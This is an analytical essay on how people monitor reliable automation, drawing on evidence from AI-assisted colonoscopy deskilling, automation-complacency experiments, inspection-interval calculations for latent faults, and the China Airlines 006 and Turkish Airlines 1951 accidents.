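The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. After that, the date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. They compared only examinations done without AI, from about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

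Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The study's 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so long experience evidently did not rule out a decline.

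Years since graduation did not predict detection either, but the result is imprecise. The estimated odds of finding an adenoma fell by 2% per year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 1% rise. Over 20 years, those limits would compound to a fall of more than half and a rise of about a fifth.

In colonoscopy, the doctor spots a suspicious growth and a laboratory establishes whether it is an adenoma. If the doctors did get worse, they probably got worse at spotting growths, since the AI had not taken over the laboratory's work. Spotting is the stage that the hypothesis expects routine practice to support.

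#### Loss of skill or loss of attention

The study can't show that the doctors lost skill. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over similar periods. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the looking, so haste could explain some of the drop. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck.

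The detection rate in examinations with AI is puzzling too. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been about 36% if nothing else had changed. It was 25.3%, lower than the rate before AI was introduced. They suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at examinations without it. The low rate could also be explained by later patients having fewer adenomas, or by busier doctors missing more of them with and without AI.

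Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change for unrelated reasons over such a short period, but the same argument applies equally to a rapid loss of skill through AI. They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who also blamed it partly on over-reliance. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, fits their explanation. If that explanation is right, a doctor who still knows what an adenoma looks like may search less thoroughly, and might recover quickly once they know that nothing is checking their work.

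#### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model a slower process, in which an organization allows its reviewers' skill to decline because an automated checker has made that skill less useful. They use signal detection theory and assume that the reviewers and the checker provide independent evidence. The squares of their sensitivities then add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

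The baseline, 0.25, is what people can do without special training. In the illustration, reviewers accept false alarms on 5% of sound work. Of the three checkers, the weakest contributes 2.25 to the sum and the strongest contributes 16.

Under the formula, a good checker makes human skill less valuable because it leaves few errors to find. The first unit of skill raises the share of errors detected from 47% to 59% with the weak checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strong one. If either checker fails completely, the same unit raises detection from 13% to 30%. With the strong checker, skill is therefore valuable only during failures. If the checker is down a fifth of the time, one unit of skill catches about 13 more errors in 100 on average with the weak checker and about 4 more with the strong one. Practice and training cost the same in both cases, so an organization with the strong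 checker spends less on them.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from observations of any organization. They describe the checker failing after it has worked for a long time, which is the worst time for it to fail. The gap then narrows because the organization resumes training, but errors in the first few periods get through before the training takes effect. If skill fades by 10% per period and training takes four periods to help, an organization that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with about 1.37 units.

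The organization in the model foresees the loss of skill and counts all the harm from missed errors, but it still lets skill decline because this minimizes its expected costs. Over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. The best checker is therefore the better choice unless errors made during a failure are especially frequent or harmful. An organization could also tell its reviewers to be more suspicious when the checker fails. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work, the initial detection rate with the best checker rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

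The mechanism depends on the checker and the reviewers being partial substitutes. If a checker highlighted patterns that only an expert could interpret, a better checker might make expertise more valuable. The model covers only checker failures that people know about. It also gives reviewers a single level of skill, although their ability to notice an oddity may fade at a different rate from their ability to establish its cause.

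Gan and Gan propose that organizations measure the loss directly by planting known errors in sound work and having reviewers look for them without the checker. They estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too coarse to detect a small decline from one period to the next, though repeated tests over longer intervals could. If reviewers also recorded their first doubts separately from their final decisions, the same tests would show whether the ability to suspect a fault or the ability to confirm one fades first.

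## Watching automation that rarely fails

If the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas because they searched less thoroughly, they were still as skilled but less attentive. Similarly, operators who supervise reliable machines may know what a fault looks like and still miss it, because they are looking at something else or because their work doesn't expose them to its symptoms.

### Controlling a system and watching one

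Studies disagree on whether people notice a failure sooner when steering a machine by hand or when watching an autopilot. Someone steering might notice sooner because the machine stops responding as it should. In L. R. Young's 1969 study, people who watched another person's tracking display took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system as the person at the controls. In 1975, A. R. Ephrath found the opposite in a simulated landing task.

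In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tried to explain the disagreement. Five university students on basic flying courses used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters made the autopilot about as accurate as each student. Sometimes the system failed, and the stick, which had mostly controlled the cursor's speed, began to control its acceleration. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the system went back to normal and the failure counted as missed. On some trials they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand.

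The table gives the average of the five students' hit rates.

| | Controlling | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking task alone | 48% | 69% |
| With an easy second task | 40% | 64% |
| With a hard second task | 35% | 52% |

Wickens and Kessel concluded that students detected failures considerably faster when controlling the cursor than when watching, and only slightly less accurately. Their accuracy score combines hits with false alarms, which were a little rarer when students were controlling (12% of six-second intervals, against 14%). But students missed about half of the failures when controlling and under a third when watching. Average detection times include only the failures that students caught, so the faster average for controlling comes from a smaller and possibly easier set of failures.

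The two roles supply different cues. A person at the controls can feel that their hand has to move differently, which Wickens and Kessel call *proprioceptive* information. After a failure, students at the controls moved the stick faster as they adapted to the new behaviour. Their detections built up quickly for the first second or so and then much more slowly. But adapting brings the cursor back towards the target, which removes the visible sign of the failure. The autopilot did not adapt, so a larger error stayed on the screen, and the watching students' detections built up steadily. Young's watchers lacked both advantages, because they saw the display of a person who was adapting and could not feel the stick.

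The evidence that students relied on the feel of the stick is modest. How fast they moved it only weakly predicted how soon they noticed a failure. Gawron describes a 1978 follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance. They expected detection to suffer, but it didn't. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because people can feel where their hand is without resistance. In the same follow-up work, people were more accurate as well as faster when they were in control, so the many misses in 1977 may have been due more to those five students than to being in control.

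#### Pilots in a landing simulator

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite with pilots. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots flew simulated approaches with no outside view. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither, and the experimenters varied the wind. Pilots noticed a failure significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying. They missed failures only in an axis they were flying by hand.

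Ephrath and Curry report that workload was lowest when pilots only watched and highest when they flew by hand. (Gawron's review reverses this, apparently by mistake.) Workload can't explain the whole difference in detection times, because they did not rise steadily with it. When Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and the pilot's role, the role mattered most.

The type of failure probably mattered too. Wickens and Kessel point out that Ephrath's failures gradually pushed the aircraft off its path without changing how it responded to the controls. A pilot flying by hand corrects such a drift with the same movements they would use against a gust of wind, so the pilot learns little from them, and the correction hides the drift. If an autopilot is flying and does not correct the drift, the error stays visible on the instruments.

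#### Rouse's reconciliation

W. B. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them cues that reveal the failures and leaves them enough spare capacity to use those cues. Otherwise, in his view, controlling the system only takes attention away from detection. Gawron finds this "eminently plausible", and the part about cues fits both sets of experiments. A change in how the machine responds is easier to feel when controlling it, while a slow drift is easier to see when nobody is correcting it.

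The part about workload has less support. Wickens and Kessel's second task made detection worse in both roles but did not reduce the speed advantage of controlling. In 1980 they found that mental arithmetic interfered with detection when people watched an autopilot, while a second tracking task interfered when people controlled the system. The kind of extra work an operator has may therefore matter as much as the amount.

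A rule that pilots should fly by hand to notice faults would thus make some faults easier to notice and others harder. It might still help a pilot who otherwise only watches. Wickens and Kessel's students alternated between controlling and watching, so when they watched, they had recently felt how the system normally behaved. The researchers expected controlling to have a larger advantage if different people did each task.

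### Backing up an automatic monitor

Many operators supervise a machine that detects faults, and have to catch the ones it misses. Gawron reports a 1996 summary by Parasuraman and colleagues of a study in which people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while also watching the engine gauges, either unaided or as a backup to an automatic monitor. People who watched the gauges unaided detected 70% of malfunctions, while those backing up the monitor detected fewer than 40% of the ones it missed.

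Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether this depends on how steadily the automation performs. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation with the same three tasks. For some, the automatic monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than the others did.

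*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from the centre. The automation corrected 14 of them at the high-reliability setting and nine at the low one, leaving two or seven for the participant. The participant had ten seconds to notice each of these shifts and press a key, while a green "OK" light stayed on. After the first 40 minutes, people whose automation alternated between the settings detected more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while detection stayed low among those whose automation kept to one setting.

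The number of failures can't explain this difference. People with alternating reliability had an average of 4.5 malfunctions to catch per block, the same as the average across the high and low constant settings. Results for the two constant settings also didn't differ reliably. The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a fixed attitude that people form when they first meet something and keep when it behaves the same way again. A simpler possibility is that each unreliable period reminded people to keep looking.

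For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automatic monitor off, so participants had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. People who had worked with constant reliability improved but still performed worse than the others.

The 1993 study also tested people whose only task was to monitor the automation. They detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So people could recognize the malfunctions, and the misses came from how they divided their attention among several tasks.

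### Failures that happen once

Even the more reliable automation in the 1992 experiment missed a malfunction every five minutes. No airline would use such a system, and a pilot may work for years without seeing an automatic monitor fail. One could therefore argue that these experiments reveal little about how people treat automation that rarely fails.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once. One group performed all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task. People with all three tasks were worse at catching the automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The same was true of the simple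 watching task. Among those who only monitored the engines, the timing of the failure made no difference.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether people flying a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse when the displays took more mental effort to check. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same two studies, and adds that people who expressed more trust in automation, and said they used it more often, monitored less well overall.

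If people miss more failures when failures are rare, as these results suggest, then experiments with frequent failures underestimate the problem. A student in a laboratory still has much less to lose than a pilot, but a pilot has a whole career, rather than a single session, to get used to a machine that works.

Even so, as in Gan and Gan's model of reviewers, a better machine can more than make up for a weaker human check. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 87.5% of malfunctions and its operator catches 40% of the rest. Together they miss 7.5% of malfunctions. If a better monitor catches 99.9% and its operator catches only 10% of the rest, they miss 0.09%.

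### Fading attention, complacency and low expectations

Operators may miss rare failures for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Their attention may fade during a long watch, which is called the *vigilance decrement*. They may trust the machine and check it less than they should, which is called complacency. Or they may look at the right gauge but apply a stricter criterion, needing more evidence before deciding that something is wrong, because they expect faults to be rare.

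Suppose a pressure gauge drifts upwards and the operator doesn't report it. If the operator's attention has faded, a break should help. If the operator has stopped checking the gauge because the controller has always kept the pressure steady, a break won't help, but a surprise test might. If the operator saw the drift and took it for normal variation, a second gauge would help more than looking more often. A record of eye movements could show whether the operator looked, but the missing report alone could mean any of the three.

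The experiments give some evidence for each explanation. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants got worse at the simple watching task even without an elaborate set of other tasks to distract them, which suggests that time alone can make people miss more. Time can't fully explain the decline in supervising automation, because people in the 1992 experiment whose automation alternated in reliability worked just as long as the others and kept detecting most failures. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring declined as people gained experience with the system and trusted it more. That looks more like a change in beliefs about the machine than tiredness, although boredom could also build up from one session to the next. When the automatic monitor stopped working altogether, people who had been missing its failures began to catch more of them, as expected if frequent failures had changed their expectations.

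Expecting few failures can also lead an operator to check less often, so complacency and a strict criterion may have the same origin. Complacency implies that the operator has made a mistake, but a strict criterion need not, since it is correct to expect few failures from a machine that seldom fails.

### When looking less often is reasonable

Whether an operator who misses a malfunction counts as complacent depends on the definition. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction, which would make every missed malfunction a case of complacency. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quoted in 1992, defines it as self-satisfaction that may result in a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Under that definition, an investigator has to show that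 the operator's assumption was unjustified.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure is not enough to show complacency. An operator with limited attention and several things to watch should seldom check one that almost never fails, and so will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. One cannot call that operator complacent without knowing how often a sensible operator would have checked.

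A simple calculation shows how such a standard could work. Suppose an operator looks at a display every T minutes, and each look costs c in neglected work elsewhere. Failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and each does harm h for every minute that it goes unnoticed. On average, a failure begins halfway between two looks, so the operator notices it after T/2 minutes. The average cost per minute is then

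c/T + λhT/2.

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the harm from failures that the operator hasn't yet noticed. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c/λh).

If a minute of unnoticed failure is 100 times as bad as having to make one check, and failures come once in 1,000 minutes, the operator should check about every four and a half minutes. If the machine is 100 times as reliable, the best interval is ten times as long, about 45 minutes. The average delay before noticing a failure then grows from just over 2 minutes to about 22, so an operator who follows the best schedule will seem increasingly careless as the machine improves.

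The formula assumes that harm grows at a steady rate and that one look is enough to reveal the failure. Neither is true for an aircraft that could hit the ground within 30 seconds. Checking every 45 minutes, or even every four and a half, would be useless. The operator must either watch almost continuously or have an alarm.

#### Whether participants looked too little

The 1992 experiment gave people ten seconds to respond to a malfunction. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 25 seconds, and always recognized a malfunction when they saw one, would catch 40% of them. Someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch 83%. A large difference in detection may therefore arise because some people glanced about twice as often as others, and neither detection rate is evidence of how often they should have glanced.

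The researchers had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management once the automation took over the gauges, while still supervising the automation. A participant who rarely looked at the gauges could reasonably claim to be following instructions.

People whose automation alternated in reliability caught more malfunctions than the others, without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management. This is the best evidence that the others looked at the gauges too little. If the extra attention to the gauges didn't hurt performance on those two tasks, the others could have watched more closely too. But with only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in performance.

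An investigator who wants to show that an operator monitors too little would first need to set a standard for how often the operator should look, based on the failure rate, the harm a delay would do and the operator's other duties. The investigator would then record how often the operator looks. The judgment would not depend on whether anything failed, so an operator who never looked at a vital gauge would be monitoring too little even on a day when nothing went wrong.

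The failure rate an operator assumes should be one that their evidence supports. A machine that fails once every 333 hours on average still has about a 5% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. An operator who stops checking it altogether after 1,000 hours without a failure is therefore assuming more than that experience can show. If the designers have tested the machine for a million hours and told the operator so, not checking may be reasonable.

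### Experienced operators

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. People can also show *automation bias*, in which they rely too much on an imperfect decision aid, and so overlook problems it doesn't report or follow its advice when it is wrong. The review similarly concludes that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals.

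Pilots in the engine-monitoring experiments that Gawron describes seem to have done better than other participants, but they still detected fewer than 60% of malfunctions. The pilots had not used the simulated automation for long, so these results can't show how pilots treat a system they have used for years.

#### Railway signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who had each worked for at least five years with Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. It doesn't show in advance which route it will set, so signallers have to anticipate it and step in if they prefer another route. The researchers carried out 24 observations of 90 minutes each at eight workstations in four signalling centres, noting every five seconds what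 the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Not engaged in signalling | 22% | 4–66% |

Balfe and colleagues counted monitoring only when a signaller was doing nothing else, so the signallers probably watched the screens for more than 48% of the time. Balfe's team classed monitoring as *active* if the signaller sat up and *passive* if the signaller sat back. Active spells lasted 13 seconds on average and passive spells 27. Signallers often intervened straight after a passive spell, so they must have been taking in some information while sitting back.

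The operators' longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes, and their longest spell at the desk without any signalling activity was 4 minutes and 35 seconds. After a gap that long, an operator could still catch a problem that lasts ten minutes, but not one that needs attention within ten seconds.

The amount of monitoring varied widely even at the same workstation, at the same time of day and with almost the same trains. The researchers attribute this to differences between individuals. But one signaller they observed twice at the same workstation behaved very differently on the two days, although operations reportedly ran smoothly on both, so some of the variation may be from day to day.

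Signallers who seldom intervened were more likely to say that they understood the system and trusted it. Those who monitored little did not report more trust than those who monitored a lot, contrary to what Bailey and Scerbo's results would suggest. The groups had only five to eight members each, so the study could have missed a real difference. Some of the differences it did find could be due to chance. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements for three activities, and about three of these 57 comparisons would reach the usual standard of significance even if no real differences existed. They found nine significant differences, so some are probably real, but nobody can tell which.

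The study shows that experienced people can work with reliable automation and still keep watching it. This may be easier in signallers' work than in a laboratory task, because signallers regularly disagree with the automation's choices. Looking at the screen is therefore useful several times an hour, even if the system never breaks down. The study doesn't show whether the signallers monitored enough, because the researchers introduced no failures and the signallers knew that someone was watching them.

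### Taking back control

After noticing a failure, an operator may have to take over the work. Gawron describes a 1996 simulator study in which Beringer exposed 29 pilots to autopilot malfunctions. They took 21 to 85 seconds to respond to a slow change in pitch, and 12 to 54 seconds to respond to a much faster roll. Some disconnected the autopilot immediately, while others overrode it by hand.

An earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, described in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), found that when automation performs more of a task, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

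Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to find conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other, and move one aircraft to a different height. Half worked with automation that did this for them. The other half had a more limited aid that highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and these students had to decide which pairs needed action. Both kinds of automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

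Students with the more extensive automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students with the limited aid, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. One likely reason is that they had less cause to study the traffic, while the other students had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout. But students with the limited aid also intervened more often in pairs that were not in conflict, so they may have been faster partly because they required less evidence before acting. The response time includes noticing the pair, judging its future path and giving the instruction, so it doesn't show which of these took longer.

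A smaller study had a similar result. In Kerstholt and Passenier's second experiment on simulated ships, which Gawron also reviews, 30 maritime students had help diagnosing disturbances. Some entered values into the support system themselves, while others received the diagnosis from a fully automatic system. Both systems gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one. After the researchers removed the support, the students who had entered values approached problems more methodically.

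Short periods of automation may do little harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform a task by hand for ten minutes, let automation do it for ten minutes and then take it back. They found no lasting drop in performance after people took over again. But each group had only six people, and no failure occurred at the handover. The participants also knew when they would have to take over, unlike an operator facing an unexpected failure.

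#### Predicting a poor takeover

If an operator's condition predicts how well they will take over, a system could reduce their workload or give them back part of the task before a failure. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict missed by the automation fell by a factor of 1.75. For each point of fatigue, the odds fell by a factor of 1.40.

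Higher trust, by contrast, went with better performance. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.36 times as high. The researchers suggest that trust may have increased as students learned to predict the automation's behaviour, including its errors. Bailey and Scerbo linked trust to poor monitoring, but the two results are compatible. Someone who trusts a machine because they know when it fails has a reason to check it at those times, unlike someone who trusts it because it has never failed.

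The ratings are not yet a reliable warning. In an earlier study, Griffiths and colleagues found that students took over more slowly after their trust had risen, and that rising fatigue made some of them faster. The 2025 study did not replicate either result, even among the 102 students who used the same type of automation as in the earlier study. Stopping every three minutes to answer questions may also have kept the students more alert than operators who work without interruption.

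## Latent faults in machine components

Operators can notice a fault only once it disturbs something they can see, hear or feel. Until then, the fault is latent. A backup pump, for example, can stay seized for months while every reading in the control room is normal. A fault can stay hidden because the part is idle until someone needs it, the fault grows slowly or comes and goes, automation corrects its effects, or the sensor that should reveal it is also faulty.

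### Faulty parts and faulty organizations

Safety researchers also use "latent" in a different sense. The psychologist James Reason applied it to organizational conditions that exist long before an accident and help to cause it. Woods and colleagues follow him in counting badly designed computer displays as latent failures, since such displays can stay in use without causing an accident. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting, contrasts latent problems in management and regulation with the events that trigger an accident, such as a hardware failure.

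The same chapter discusses a fire on the research ship *Aurora Australis* that involved both a component fault and organizational conditions. A fuel line to the main engine split, and diesel ignited on hot turbochargers. Any weakness in the line before it split was a latent fault. The organizational conditions were that the ship's operators had fitted flexible hoses without recorded approval, and that the engineers who knew about the hoses under the floor plates had since left. A pressure test might have found a weak line, but it would not have shown that nobody on board remembered where the hoses ran.

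### Parts that stand idle

A backup pump does nothing until someone needs it, so a broken one looks the same as a working one. Engineers therefore test such parts at intervals. Between tests, the important measure is the part's *unavailability*, the share of time it would not work if needed.

Suppose the part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Every T hours a technician tests it, always discovers a failure if there is one, and repairs it at once. The probability that the part has failed by t hours after a test is

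1 − e^(−λt),

which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2.

The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which is slightly lower. If λ is 0.0001 per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours on average, testing every 1,000 hours gives an unavailability of about 5%. Testing every 100 hours reduces it to about 0.5%. If operators need the pump once in 10,000 hours, they will find it failed about once in 200,000 hours with the longer interval and once in 2 million hours with the shorter one.

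Watching the pump's display can't replace the test, because the display shows no flow whether the idle pump is healthy or has failed. Each look has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of a fault, so an operator who ignored the display would not be complacent. Meanwhile the probability of a failure keeps growing, and it reaches 58% after a year (8,760 hours) without a test. A year without trouble from the pump is no reassurance either, because the pump has not run.

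Testing more often is not always better. If each test takes the pump out of service for τ hours, the total unavailability is

λT/2 + τ/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). With a two-hour test, the best interval is 200 hours, and the pump is unavailable 2% of the time. Testing every 100 hours would raise this to 2.5%.

A test also reveals only failures in the functions it exercises. If a technician starts the motor with the outlet valve shut, the test will not reveal a blocked outlet pipe. Suppose one failure in ten is of a kind that the test misses. The chance that the pump has had such a failure grows as if nobody tested it, and reaches 58% after ten years.

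#### An autopilot with little to do

A dead autopilot can be almost as hard to notice as a broken backup pump. On a smooth approach it has little to correct, so the aircraft flies much the same without it for a while. This probably explains why the pilots in Vreuls's experiment missed dead autopilots far more often than drifting ones, and took about twice as long to notice them when they had no caution light. The average times presumably leave out the failures pilots missed, in which case they understate the difference.

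Gawron adds that pilots took longest to notice a dead autopilot when it had stopped controlling pitch, the angle of the nose. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. The light can reveal a failure even when the aircraft needs no correction, just as a test can reveal a fault in the pump.

Vreuls's team also simulated failures in which the autopilot's *flare mode* did not engage. This mode raises the nose just before touchdown, so it is idle for almost the whole flight, and a pilot has only moments to notice that it hasn't started.

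### Faults that grow slowly

Suppose a bearing's temperature rises by 0.1°C a day and also varies by about 1°C from one day to the next. An operator who compares each reading with the previous day's will see nothing unusual, although the bearing will be 36°C hotter after a year. What the operator considers normal rises with the temperature. Gai and Curry's model observer would have the same weakness if it predicted each reading only from the last few. Comparing the current reading with one taken when the bearing was new would reveal the drift.

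If the operator's idea of a normal reading stays fixed, slow faults may be less dangerous than they seem. In Gai and Curry's model, halving the rate of a drift increases the detection time by about 41% but doubles the time the reading takes to reach any given danger level. The operator notices the fault later but still has more time left to deal with it.

Beringer's simulator studies show a similar trade-off. In the 1997 study with Harris, pilots noticed a violent roll much sooner than a slow pitch change, but the roll could leave them further from level flight. The roll turned the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, so the aircraft could have banked 13° to 73° by the time pilots responded. Pilots took 3.6 to 15.8 seconds to respond to a sudden nose-down failure. The slow pitch change would have moved the nose only about 15° by the time the slowest pilot responded. These angles assume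 a constant rate of movement.

The roll times from Beringer's 1996 study are harder to interpret. The aircraft rolled at six degrees per second, so it would have banked 71° by the shortest response time and completed most of a full roll by the longest. Either the roll stopped at some limit or the times include more than the time taken to notice the failure.

The drifting attitude indicator in the 1997 study was a worse kind of slow fault than a drift of the aircraft itself, which every working instrument gradually shows. The pilot has to notice that the faulty instrument's reading differs from the others, and a pilot who follows it will steer the aircraft off course.

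### Automation that compensates

A controller can hide a fault by correcting its effects. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level stays where it should be. The leak then shows up in the valve's position instead of the level. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

In 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet, and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could counter this with control surfaces on the wings but not with the rudder. For about two and a half minutes, it kept the wings almost level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight from its data recorder and described these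 events in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

Then the wheel reached 22.9°, the furthest the autopilot could turn it. The airspeed was still falling, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. Fifty seconds later it had banked 23°, and 17 seconds after that, 64°. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries.

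The crew knew about the engine and were trying to restart it, but the autopilot hid how little control it had left. The position of the wheel and the falling airspeed, which the first officer had pointed out, were signs of this. The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. That judgment is fair about the airspeed, but a pilot who checked only whether the wings were level would have found them level until shortly before he lost control.

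### Faults that come and go

The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, four days and one day before the accident. Both times the crew had just reduced thrust to idle above 40,000 feet, and the engine worked normally after they restarted it at a lower altitude. After the second loss, mechanics replaced several parts and ran the engine on the ground, where it performed normally. The three failures may not have had the same cause, but if the fault appeared only in thin air, a ground run could not have revealed it.

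Intermittent faults also make useless repairs look successful. Suppose a fault appears at random on 13% of flights, and a mechanic replaces a part that has nothing to do with it. The next ten flights still have a 25% chance of passing without the fault, and the chance of an unbroken run doesn't fall below 5% until the 22nd flight. A mechanic who hears no complaints for a few days therefore has little evidence that the repair worked.

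### A faulty sensor on Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

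The accident began with one of the aircraft's two *radio altimeters*, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio signal's return. The left altimeter supplied the captain's display and the *autothrottle*, which controls engine thrust. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot that was flying the aircraft. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had registered a fault. But the left altimeter classed its reading of −8 feet as valid, because that was within the range it was designed to measure.

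The autothrottle normally cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown, when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out far enough and certain other conditions hold. On flight 1951, a false height reading of −8 feet met the height condition while the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet, and the autothrottle cut the thrust. The autopilot, which had the correct height, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its descent path, so the speed fell.

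#### The altimeter's history

Recordings of 1,143 flights by this aircraft over the previous ten months contained 148 false heights. Pilots had reported only a few of them. The displays don't show radio heights above 2,500 feet, so pilots could not see some of the errors. Others appeared on a display but may have had no effect that anyone noticed. On two flights shortly before the accident, a false height had put the autothrottle into its landing mode. The crews did not log these incidents, either because they could not reproduce the problem on the ground or because it had not recurred on the return flight.

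The airline's mechanics had been dealing with such faults for years. Between January 2008 and February 2009, they recorded 235 radio altimeter faults on 52 aircraft, 16 of them on the one that crashed. They replaced antennas, exchanged computers, reset systems and fitted gaskets to keep out moisture. A system often worked again after they replaced an antenna, but an intermittent fault would sometimes have gone away by itself. The altimeter's built-in test did not reliably detect the faults, and the left altimeter's computer passed it even after the crash. Investigators never found a single root cause, although the manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed from one antenna to the other without reaching the ground.

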